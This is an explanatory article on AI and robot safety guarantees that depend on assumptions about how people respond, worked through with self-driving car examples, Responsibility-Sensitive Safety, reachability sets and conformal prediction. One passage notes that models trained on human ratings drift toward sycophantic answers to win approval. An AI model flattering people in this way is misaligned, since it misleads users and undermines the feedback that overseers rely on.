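# Safety guarantees that depend on assumptions about how humans will respond

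## What does a safety guarantee assume about people?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that, under certain conditions, the system will not cause harm, or that the probability of harm will not exceed a stated limit. Engineers prove such statements mathematically or support them with statistics. When the system works among people, at least one of the conditions is a response assumption, which is an assumption about how people will act when they meet the system. For example, the guarantee may depend on pedestrians staying below a certain speed, a supervisor noticing a dangerous action, or the people who grade a chatbot's answers preferring the true ones. Control engineers have long relied on such conditions for aircraft and robots, and some researchers now want to extend the method to chatbots and other general AI systems.

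Take a self-driving car that approaches a zebra crossing on a green light. A pedestrian stands on the pavement in front of the crossing, facing a red one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, work through this case for Mobileye, a company that builds driving technology. If she enters the road while the car can still stop, the car must brake. Otherwise it may assume that she stays on the pavement, and so it keeps its normal speed. The resulting guarantee has this form:

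*If the person behaves within model A, the probability of harm is at most δ.*

Here A is the assumption that the pedestrian will not step out once the car is too close to stop, and δ covers everything else that might go wrong, such as a brake failure. Software verifiers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) explains that once the input violates the assumption, the system's behaviour is no longer guaranteed. When a robot works with people, the input comes from a person.

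The pedestrian's own risk has no "if" in front of it. To get from the conditional figure to hers takes one line of probability theory, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied to scientific reports about catastrophes. A report that puts a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, has given its probability on the supposition that the report's own argument is sound. With a response assumption in place of the argument, their formula reads:

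P(harm) = P(harm | A holds) · P(A holds) + P(harm | A fails) · P(A fails)

The guarantee caps the first factor at δ, and P(A holds) cannot exceed 1. About P(harm | A fails) the guarantee contains nothing at all, so the only safe ceiling for it is also 1. That leaves

P(harm) ≤ δ + P(A fails).

Suppose δ is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that A fails. The bound is then 1.0001%. If engineers spend a year improving the proof until δ is one in a billion, the bound is still about 1%. This bound may be too pessimistic, because most people who step out in front of a car do not get hit. If only one failure of A in a thousand ends in harm, the total drops to about 11 in a million. That is still eleven times the advertised figure, and the one-in-a-thousand rate is a new claim about people that needs support. In a similar calculation by Ord and colleagues, a reported risk of one in a billion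 becomes just over one in a million when the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and a flawed argument carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

The 1% can also mean two different things. One pedestrian in a hundred may step out, in which case problems occur steadily and the company soon learns of them. Or the engineers may be 99% confident in a model that is either right at every crossing or wrong at every crossing. The bound for a single encounter is the same, but in the second case a whole fleet may be exposed at once.

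It is also hard to show that P(A fails) is as low as δ by watching people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if an event has a small probability p, a test of 1/p independent trials has at least a 13.5% chance of missing it entirely. A team could therefore watch a million pedestrians and see nobody step out, even if the true rate is one in a million.

### The people in the guarantee

The pedestrian is a bystander, someone the system affects even though she has agreed to nothing and may not know it is there. Guarantees also involve people in three other roles, as supervisors, sources of training signal and attackers, and each role requires different assumptions about their behavior.

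A supervisor watches the system and is supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved both a supervisor and a bystander. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded her tracking history at each change. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted a line from the agency's documents that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the full report, however, the software could predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed speed as long as it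 kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The software finally detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before braking, and it gave no alert when that second began. Uber's engineers built in the delay because they feared false alarms, and they relied on the operator to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

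A supervisor who stops a share c of the dangerous actions (the catch rate) reduces the second term of the bound to (1 − c) · P(A fails). With a catch rate of 90%, the 1% above becomes 0.1%. But c has to be the catch rate when the bystander assumption has failed, after hours in which nothing happened, not an average over a training course. The NTSB also found that Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing, although it had the recordings.

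People can also shape a system before anyone uses it, by helping to train it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe fine-tuning on human examples and feedback as the main approach to safety in generative AI. This approach assumes that people's ratings track what is true or harmless. When they don't, the error becomes part of the system wherever it is used. Bajcsy and Fisac already see a symptom of this in sycophantic answers, which appear as a model learns to win approval.

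Attackers want the harm to happen, or at least want something the safeguards are meant to prevent. Guarantees against them assume some limit to their skill, money or patience. The same person can fill several of these roles at different times. In one week, a user might follow a chatbot's medical advice, click its thumbs-up button, and try to talk it out of its restrictions.

### Models of the same pedestrian

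To prove anything about the car, the engineers must describe mathematically how the woman at the red light will behave. A human model specifies what a person may do in a given situation, or how likely each action is. The common models describe her quite differently.

The most cautious choice is a **worst-case set** of human actions. The car must be safe against every action in the set, and the actions are not assigned probabilities. Bajcsy and Fisac prove a general theorem of this type. A filter that checks each of an AI system's actions before it takes effect can keep the system out of failure for all time, provided every human action stays inside a "predictive action bound". The designer chooses this bound, which can range from everything a person could do to only behaviour that meets some norm.

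Under the most cautious assumptions, our car cannot pass the crossing at all. Suppose the pedestrian can be in its path within half a second, and the car needs half a second to react before it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, the car travels 0.5v metres while it reacts and another v²/14 while it brakes. When it is between 0.5v and 0.5v + v²/14 metres from her, she can get in front of it and it can no longer stop in time. This stretch of road is about 14 metres long at 50 km/h and about half a metre at 10 km/h, and it disappears only when the car is at a standstill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car surrounded by traffic on a highway and similarly conclude that absolute safety would mean never leaving the parking lot.

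One solution is to shrink the set with data. Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, compute a pedestrian's reachable set, meaning all the positions she could occupy after a given time. Their motivating example is a zebra crossing where the conventional set is so large that neither of two approaching cars may proceed. They sort recorded walks by the walker's behaviour and build a smaller set from the walks that match the person in view. They then prove that this set contains every position she can reach. The smaller set lets traffic flow somewhat better, but the proof adds two assumptions about people, that the recordings contain the real limits of such behaviour and that the software has classified her behaviour correctly.

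**Rule-based bounds** narrow the set of human actions a guarantee must cover by assuming that people behave reasonably. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, formalises the duty of care from tort law. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, it assumes that someone standing still may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then brake at the same rate. She could cover up to 25 cm in each phase, so cars must be able to stay at least 50 cm from where she stood. (For a person running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the same arithmetic yields nearer 5.) At the red light the bound is tighter still, since the car may assume that she will not move.

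This requires very little caution, but it changes the meaning of "harm". If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car hits her, and under the model it is not responsible. The guarantee is only that the car will not *cause* an accident. The paper acknowledges the trade-off. Every parameter is an assumption about other road users, and a looser assumption makes the model sounder but the driving more timid. The paper calls for regulators to set the values. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the Technical University of Munich, reduces the problem by assuming that road users obey traffic rules until it detects one of them breaking a rule. It then predicts a larger area for that person, which leaves the car less room to drive in. This helps with a cyclist who has been weaving for a block, but not with the pedestrian, whose first violation is stepping into the road.

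The remaining models attach probabilities. Under **noisy rationality**, also known as Boltzmann rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, use it to steer a robot among walking people. In their formula the probability of an action u is

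P(u) = exp(β · Q(u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(u′))

where Q(u) is the value of the action to the person, given where she is and where she wants to go, and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

If the pedestrian can either wait or step out, and waiting is worth 4 units more to her (an invented figure), the chance that she steps out depends on β. Lu and colleagues use β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 in an example about a shopper, and for the pedestrian these values give chances of 40%, 12% and 0.25%. Their planner heavily penalizes any path with a collision probability of 10% or more, so a car with a similar planner would probably brake for her if β were 0.5 and drive past if it were 1.5. Because β can't be observed directly, *Probabilistically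 Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats it as a measure of how well the model explains the person's movements so far, and lets the robot revise it as it watches. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) examines how long this revision takes for a walking pedestrian.

Noisy rationality gives every action some probability, but it assumes that mistakes are rarer the worse their consequences. It therefore doesn't account for the mistake of a woman who is reading her phone and hasn't seen the car, because she has made no estimate of the danger. *LESS is More* (2020) shows that the prediction also depends on how the modeller lists the options. If "step out" is replaced with five nearly identical ways of stepping out, the predicted chance that she does so rises from 0.25% to 1.2% at β = 1.5, although nothing about her has changed.

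Game theory also accounts for the pedestrian's predictions about the car. In a **best response** model, each person takes the action that is best for her given what she expects the other side to do. When both sides' expectations are correct, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose crossing in front of a car that yields is worth 1 to her, being hit is worth −100, and waiting is worth 0. She should cross only if she is more than about 99% sure that the car will yield. At a red light she will rarely be that sure, so in the model she waits and the car drives on without extra caution. The model excludes everyone who misjudges the car or does not look. Even for perfect reasoners, it may not give a single prediction, because "she waits and the car goes" and "she crosses and the car yields" can both be equilibria.

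**Quantal response** combines strategic reasoning with noise, so the pedestrian is noisily rational about payoffs that depend on what she expects the car to do. With β at 1.5, a pedestrian who thinks that cars yield 95% of the time steps out with a probability of about 0.23%. If she thinks they yield 98% of the time, the probability is 18%. Under the best-response model, she waits in both cases. A car that relies on quantal response therefore needs an estimate of how often pedestrians expect cars to yield, and it must slow down as that estimate rises.

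**Learned predictors** don't use a theory of why people move. Engineers train a neural network on recorded traffic, and it predicts that people will move as others did in similar scenes. Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for pedestrians in traffic from Argoverse 2, a collection of driving data, and a network that outperformed earlier ones on it. For the woman at the red light, such a network will in effect estimate how often people like her stepped out in the recordings. This sacrifices little caution in ordinary traffic, since most people do the usual thing. But the network has no basis for predicting what the recordings lack, and learned predictors do worst on rare events. Lu and colleagues add that it is difficult to inspect how the network arrives at its output, which makes it hard to use where lives depend on it.

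"A fails" means different things in these models. A worst-case set or a rule fails when one person does something outside it. In a probabilistic model, δ already accounts for the occasional person who steps out, so the model fails when its frequencies are wrong. Such a model is harder to refute because one pedestrian's behavior can't show that the frequencies are wrong.

### How the assumption fails

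Misspecification, the gap between a human model and real behaviour, can exist from the start. Uber's software had no goal to assign to a person crossing midblock, on a road where the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path. More observation before launch would have exposed the gap. After the crash, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in one day along that stretch.

Other models start out accurate but become inaccurate because people change. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people grow less cautious around machines as they get used to them, cutting corners and leaving less room. Often the system itself causes the change, which can happen after a software update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this possibility to argue against testing in simulators. In their example, a simulator predicts accidents perfectly for one version of the driving software, but a new version makes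 a strange move, once in a hundred million times, that confuses human drivers. The simulated drivers may not be confused, since nobody has recorded how people react to that move, so the earlier validation doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for the new version. Some models exclude such changes by assumption. For example, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* supposes that the person does not react to the robot at all.

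Some people will also learn what the model is and exploit it. Anyone who knows that a car brakes for whoever steps out can stop it at will, including at night with a passenger inside. P(A fails) can't be estimated for such a person from how a crowd behaves, because someone who wants the effect of an action that one pedestrian in a million takes by accident can take that action every time. Bajcsy and Fisac see a similar danger from malicious or reckless developers, who might build systems that exploit their users' predictable reactions.

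Developers who want permission to deploy a system increasingly put such reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The assumption about how people will respond becomes one of the argument's claims. Critics look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. Suppose a company filmed 100,000 pedestrians at red lights and accurately reported that all of them waited for the car to pass. The defeater is that the company filmed them before people in that city learned that its cars always stop, and pedestrians who know this may not wait.

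## Can a robot be proved safe around people whose actions it must predict?

Engineers can prove that a robot will not hit anyone, but they must first specify where people might be over the next few seconds. Some include every place a person could physically reach. Others include only the places where a person will almost certainly be, and quantify the remaining risk. Still others assume that people will behave reasonably. This choice determines how much room the robot has to move and what has to go wrong before the proof stops applying.

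### Staying out of reach

A person's reachable set is the set of places she could be after a given time. Computing it requires her starting position and speed, with their measurement errors, equations of motion, and limits on what she can do, such as a top speed. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) applied this method to the traffic around an automated car and tested it in drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The car cannot collide with anyone if the space it will occupy never overlaps with anyone else's reachable set, as long as everyone stays within the modelled behaviour.

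The sets grow with time, so a car can't check a whole journey in advance. It can check the next stretch of its plan plus a fallback, such as braking to a standstill. The car follows the plan if it passes the check, and otherwise carries out the fallback from the last plan that passed. A car that starts out safe therefore always has a safe manoeuvre left. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* describes a safety layer for urban traffic that uses such fallbacks and works on top of a car's existing planning software. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) accounts for blind spots by adding sets for road users who might be hidden there, and its planner prevented every collision in three intersection scenarios.

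How fast the sets grow depends on the assumed limits. A literature review summarised by IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional body, includes a top speed of 1.8 metres per second for a walker and 12.4 for a running jaywalker, about the peak speed of an Olympic sprint champion. After three seconds, the walker could be anywhere within 5.4 metres and the runner within 37, an area almost fifty times as large. A fully cautious engineer has to use the larger figure for everyone.

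In a crowd, a robot that must allow for every possible human movement may find no safe path. Suppose people stand four metres apart and each might walk in any direction at 1.8 metres per second. The areas that neighbours could reach meet after 1.1 seconds, so a robot that plans two seconds ahead finds no gap between them. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes this as the freezing robot problem. Past a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Stopping does not fully restore the guarantee, because people can still walk into the robot, so the proof holds only if such a collision with a stationary robot does not count as harm.

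The usual solution is to assume more about people. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built a planner based on the assumption that people will cooperate to avoid collisions, and studied navigation over 488 runs. Under this assumption, the safety proof depends on how people react to the robot's behaviour. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) keeps its predictions narrow by assuming that pedestrians are rational and obey the road code, which the paper calls a "somewhat strict assumption". The urban safety layer with fallbacks also covers only what others may do within traffic rules.

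Limited computing time can also lead to predictions that leave out some possible motions. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) describes a method that takes 0.15 seconds for a simulated small vehicle, compared with 0.46 seconds to compute the full set of positions the vehicle could reach. The method is faster because it calculates only how far the vehicle could move toward the robot, and does so for the one version of the vehicle that gets almost the farthest. The result falls up to 4.8% short of the full set, or about 9 centimetres in the worst reported case. This gap is harmless in most planning, but it leaves a safety proof incomplete because a vehicle might be able to enter the missing strip. The method also assumes that the other vehicle's acceleration stays within about 0.5 metres per second squared of the current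 estimate, which would not hold if the driver braked sharply.

### Accepting a small probability of collision

An engineer can plan for almost everything a person might do when planning for everything is impractical. The software predicts the person's path, draws a tube around it that should contain her with probability 1 − δ, and keeps the robot out of the tube. The proof then caps the risk at δ, provided the tube does contain her with probability at least 1 − δ.

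Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that these tubes are unreliable at the levels of δ that matter for safety. The lowest δ they could find in the literature was 0.001. A car with that guarantee for every 10 seconds of driving may fail once in 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. They estimate from US crash statistics that human drivers do better than 10⁻⁷, or one failure in about 28,000 hours, and they want robots to reach 10⁻⁸.

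The three-hour figure is the worst case the guarantee permits. A real car would usually do better, but for reasons that are not part of the guarantee. On an empty road the risk is close to zero whatever δ is, and a car that replans every second can often recover when somebody leaves the tube.

To see how reliable the tubes are, Cheng and colleagues used highD, a collection of car trajectories that drones filmed above German highways. They cut it into 10-second pieces. A model saw the first 2 seconds and the surrounding traffic, and had to predict the remaining 8. The researchers then made the task as easy as they could:

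- For each test case, the training data included cases with similar surroundings in which the car had followed nearly the same path, within two feet, for the first 2 seconds. No model had to cope with an unfamiliar situation.
- The models knew which lane each car was heading for.
- A prediction only had to hold for 2 seconds, on the assumption that the car would have replanned by then.

They fitted the most common kind of model, a Gaussian (bell curve), and counted how often cars left its tubes. For δ of 0.01 or more, the model was roughly right. Below that, it was badly wrong, often by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a tube has a nominal δ of 10⁻⁴, but cars leave it a hundred times as often. A failure expected every 28 hours would then happen every 17 minutes.

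The Gaussian fails because drivers nearly always keep to their lane but very occasionally swerve, and a bell curve fitted to their usual small deviations gives a swerve almost no probability. Combining two, three or four Gaussians did not help at low δ. Noisy rationality did no better, because in this setting an action's value is its closeness to the expected path, which reduces the noisy-rationality formula to a Gaussian. Widening the tube to a nominal δ of about 10⁻⁷ made it extend into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive alongside.

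Quantile regression does not assume a bell curve. It finds the smallest tube that contains a share 1 − δ of the recorded paths. It did much better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because hardly any recorded paths lie outside a tube with a tiny δ. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest δ they could trust was inversely proportional to the amount of data. Extending that trend, they estimated that a δ of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

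Nobody could measure a rate of 10⁻⁸ directly in highD, so that last step extrapolates over several orders of magnitude. The extrapolation has some theoretical support, because the number of examples needed is known to grow at least as fast as 1/δ, whichever learning method is used. The Gaussian's problem also has little to do with sample size. In a test on artificial data that combined a bell curve with symmetric but non-uniform noise, the fitted Gaussian produced about ten times as many violations as it was supposed to allow at low δ, and more training points did not help. The study does not show how the numbers would change for pedestrians or on city streets. Pedestrians don't keep to lanes, so they are probably no easier to predict than highway drivers.

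Progress since 2021 has been limited. Lu and colleagues' 2026 planner makes noisily rational predictions much faster, but its heavy penalty starts at a collision probability of 10%, seven orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁸. Uhlemann and colleagues' pedestrian network improved on earlier ones in ordinary traffic, but this doesn't show that it predicts rare events well. Söderlund and colleagues avoid the bell curve, but their sets are only as reliable as the recorded walks used to build them. Some robots now monitor their predictions and become more careful when these go wrong. None of these methods removes the need for about 1/δ examples.

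Engineers normally reach very low failure rates by adding backups. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, both will miss her once in 100 million times. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this works for predicting people. If a driver does something that no one has recorded, a second predictor trained on similar recordings will probably fail to predict it too.

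### Assuming reasonable conduct

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Mobileye's researchers built on the duty of care, has no δ for human behaviour. It starts from five rules familiar to most drivers: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way by force, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For each traffic situation, engineers turn the rules into a condition on present speeds and distances, and specify how the car should respond when that condition is about to fail. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this as reducing future safety to something the car can check now.

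The simplest case is following another car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rear car will not hit the front one if it keeps a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

(or zero, if the result is negative). Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate while reacting, and b is the braking it commits to afterwards. B is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. Only B is an assumption about how another driver will respond, because the other quantities describe the rear car's own behaviour or what it can measure.

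Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car is assumed to brake at 8. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 metres while reacting and another 55.1 while braking from 21 metres per second, or 65.4 in total. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres, which is almost exactly the distance given by the two-second rule that many drivers learn.

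If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres. A rear car that kept the proved distance of 40.4 metres and braked at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 23 km/h. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would avoid the crash, and the fifth rule requires the rear car to try to avoid it. A broken assumption therefore doesn't always lead to a collision, but the proof no longer rules one out.

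The proof extends to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap shrinks to d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No collision can happen during that time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to d. If everyone on the road follows the corresponding rules, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia.

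The formula compares the positions of the two cars once both have stopped, which is enough only if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a rear car with better brakes could, on paper, pass through the front car and still stop behind it. They add a term for this case, and Hasuo makes b < B an explicit condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since proved the absence of collisions along the lane with a theorem prover, software that checks each logical step. This is good protection against algebraic mistakes, but it doesn't establish what B should be.

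Koopman and colleagues think that nobody can know B for certain. The car in front may have better tyres or brakes than the factory gave it, or a driver who can press the pedal unusually hard. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), but some on public roads probably do. The rear car's braking is uncertain too, since wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope or a tight curve all reduce it. Few people would want to use a car that always allowed for the worst conditions, such as an icy hill. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. All of it is explicit in the P(A fails) term of the bound P(harm) ≤ δ + P(A fails).

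### Who decides what is reasonable?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the choice of B to regulators, but in its January 2022 overview, IEEE found only two assumptions of this kind in existing regulations. One was in a German rule that lets an automated car assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared.

IEEE 2846, a standard published that April, lists the kinds of human behaviour that developers must make assumptions about in a set of common traffic situations. For a vehicle ahead, they must assume a limit on how hard it brakes. For pedestrians crossing the road, including those who enter a crosswalk against the signal, they must assume limits on speed, response time and how quickly they change direction. Pedestrians still standing on the pavement are a less clear case. Other entries deal with oncoming traffic and with people hidden behind a bus or a building.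 The assumptions must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

IEEE now lists an amendment, 2846a-2025, whose stated scope is essentially the same as the original's. In both, IEEE excludes errors of perception and prediction from the scope and says that the standard does not guarantee overall safety. The standard gives developers a public list of values they must choose, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, offers some advice on choosing them. The list is still useful because an outsider can ask a company for its value of B and dispute it.

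It is easy to choose bad values for these assumptions. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used almost three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen and set each limit at the most extreme behaviour they recorded. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle never braked harder than 2.0 metres per second squared. No one had to make an emergency stop during the filming, so this limit is lower than the braking to expect in an emergency. The table applies this figure and some others to the example above.

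| Hardest braking assumed of the car in front (m/s²) | Where the figure comes from | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Campus footage (Certad and colleagues) | 0 m by the original formula, 1.5 m with Koopman and colleagues' correction |
| 8 | The worked example | 40.4 m |
| 10 | German rule | 45.4 m |
| No limit | The car in front may stop dead | 65.4 m |

Certad and colleagues' method is a natural way to interpret "measurable rate of occurrence", but it misses rare hard braking for the same reason that quantile regression misses rare swerves. They do not suggest driving 1.5 metres behind anyone at 72 km/h.

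### What "not at fault" leaves out

In *Implementing the RSS Model*, Mobileye promises that a car following the rules "will never cause an accident". The promise still holds if the car crashes because another driver cuts in recklessly or a pedestrian steps out too late. Hasuo compares such cases to a comet bringing the front car to an instant halt, which is physically possible but left out of the proof because nobody would blame the car behind. Reckless drivers, unlike comets, are too common to ignore, and a passenger choosing between two robotaxis would want to know the total risk of injury in each.

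Fault depends on the same parameters as the proof. Under the formal rules, a front car must not brake harder than B while the gap is unsafe, and whoever breaks the rules is responsible for the collision. Suppose a child runs into the road, the driver in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared, and an automated car hits her car from behind. The driver is responsible if B is 8, but the automated car is responsible if B is 10. A company that picks its own B is therefore deciding, to some extent, who will be responsible for its crashes. Hasuo notes that manufacturers see unclear liability as a serious burden, so they have a reason apart from safety to care about the value of B, which is a good argument for having someone else set it.

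The fifth rule reduces the problem, since a car must still try to avoid a crash that would be somebody else's fault. But the car has to plan its escape around a guess about what the other driver will do next, and the formal version assumes that she will keep doing what she is doing.

Each rule is also proved for only one traffic situation, and Hasuo expects that a complete collection would take an enormous effort. In the meantime, he suggests using the rules to supervise a more complex controller. That controller drives freely while at least one safety condition holds, and a simple, proved response takes over when the last condition is about to fail. In situations that no rule covers, the complex controller drives without a proof of safety.

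### Assuming only a last resort

In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) try to use a weaker assumption. A shield is software that checks each action of a robot's controller and overrides the unsafe ones. Their shield allows for people doing more or less what they like until a collision threatens. Inala and colleagues assume that people then take one of a few "backup actions", such as braking at some minimum rate while steering within a certain angle. They also assume that people want above all to avoid a crash, and that people allow for the robot braking gently.

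Before each action, the shield checks what could happen if the robot took it and then braked to a stop while the person took any actions in the backup set. The shield allows the action if every resulting path avoids collisions and ends with both at rest. Otherwise, the robot brakes. Inala and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe forever around anyone who fits the assumptions. Although the guarantee has "fault" in its name, they say that this assigns no blame to the person, and they make the designer responsible for choosing realistic backup actions.

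They tested the shield in simulated merges, crossings and left turns, adding it to a controller that ignored people and drove straight for its goal. With simulated people, the shielded controller was safe in every run and faster than a handcrafted controller that tried to predict collisions. Then 18 real people drove the other car with a keyboard, after being told to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded controller was still much safer than the unshielded one. It was also still faster than the handcrafted controller, but somewhat less safe. According to the paper's heading for this experiment, however, the method ensures safety for real humans.

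The theorem rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, so barring a bug, every unsafe run must have involved a person who violated them, perhaps by braking too late or too gently. Inala and colleagues had tuned the backup actions to be as aggressive as the simulated people would tolerate, and they suggest using more cautious settings and data from real drivers. That would probably help, but it would require finding out how gently real people brake when they are in a hurry, which brings back the problem of rare events.

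### Are rules better than data at excluding rare events?

Cheng and colleagues favor rules. Since no one can collect enough data to learn what happens once in 100 million times, they propose contracts that people "must surely obey", with learned predictions for the rest. One example is that a driver won't pretend to let another car merge and then speed up to hit it. A model trained on recordings has to give this some probability and will get it wrong, whereas a contract excludes it in a form that anyone can read and dispute. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a practical argument. They calculate that demonstrating a fatality rate of one in a billion hours would take some 30 billion miles of test driving, and that changing a single line of code could require repeating it all. A proof about following distance still holds after the update if the new software keeps that distance.

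These are good reasons to prefer rules as a basis for engineering, but they provide little evidence of how often people break them. The contract excludes malicious merges from the proof, but drivers can still make them. Showing that fewer than one driver in 100 million breaks a given rule would require observing a few hundred million drivers, as would fitting a tube at that level.

The defence is strongest where physics enforces the rule. Tyres and road surface limit how hard a car can brake, and engineers can measure that limit on a test track. In the example above, raising B from 8 to 10 requires 5 more metres of road and covers nearly every ordinary car. There is no such test for the woman at the red light. Habit, the law and her wish not to be hit are all that keep her on the pavement, and engineers can learn how reliable those are only by watching what people do.

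## What happens to a guarantee when people adapt to the system?

A system-induced shift is a change in people's behaviour caused by the system or an update to it. Such shifts create a problem for any guarantee based on recordings, because engineers have to approve an update using data collected before it.

### Turning past errors into a safety radius

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin for its future ones. It doesn't assume a bell curve, which was the assumption that failed in Cheng and colleagues' highway tests. For a car and a pedestrian, it has four steps:

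1. Engineers take any program that predicts pedestrians' paths and record N walks that they did not use to train it.
2. They give each walk a score, which is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the miss rate they will accept. This score is the safety radius.
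4. The car plans a route that stays clear of a circle of that radius around each predicted position.

With 99 walks and an α of 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest score, say 1.2 metres. If the next pedestrian is like the earlier ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being 1.2 metres or less. Statisticians call this probability the coverage. A bad predictor makes the radius larger but doesn't invalidate the result.

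The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any recorded one would not change the probabilities. The method also has trouble with rare events, because with fewer than about 1/α walks, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list and the radius becomes infinite.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of walks the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a radius that is too small for everyone who comes later. Engineers can protect against this by choosing a higher score. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that picks the 939th of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st, which gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%.

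### Correcting for an update

Suppose the car used a radius of 2 metres while the engineers recorded those walks. Once they cut the radius to 1.2 metres, the car passes people faster or closer, and people react, so the recorded walks and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. Recording again doesn't solve the problem, because the new walks give another radius, which changes the driving again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' solution is to limit how much each update can matter. They assume a sensitivity β, the furthest that anyone's path can move for each unit of change in the car's policy (its planned sequence of control commands). The new radius must then satisfy

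new radius ≥ measured radius + β × policy change.

The engineers deploy the new policy, record more walks, measure the radius again and repeat.

In the example, let β be 0.5 metres for each metre per second of change in the car's speed, and let the update change that speed by at most 0.6 metres per second. The new radius is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 metres. Anyone who would have stayed within 1.2 metres of their predicted position under the old policy can be at most 0.3 metres further away under the new one, so the 1.5-metre radius keeps the 90% coverage.

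The calculation is slightly circular because the policy change depends on the new radius. If each metre taken off the radius changes the car's speed by at most 1.2 metres per second, the combined effect κ is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The smallest radius that works is (measured radius + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ) = (1.2 + 0.6 × 2) / 1.6, which is again 1.5 metres.

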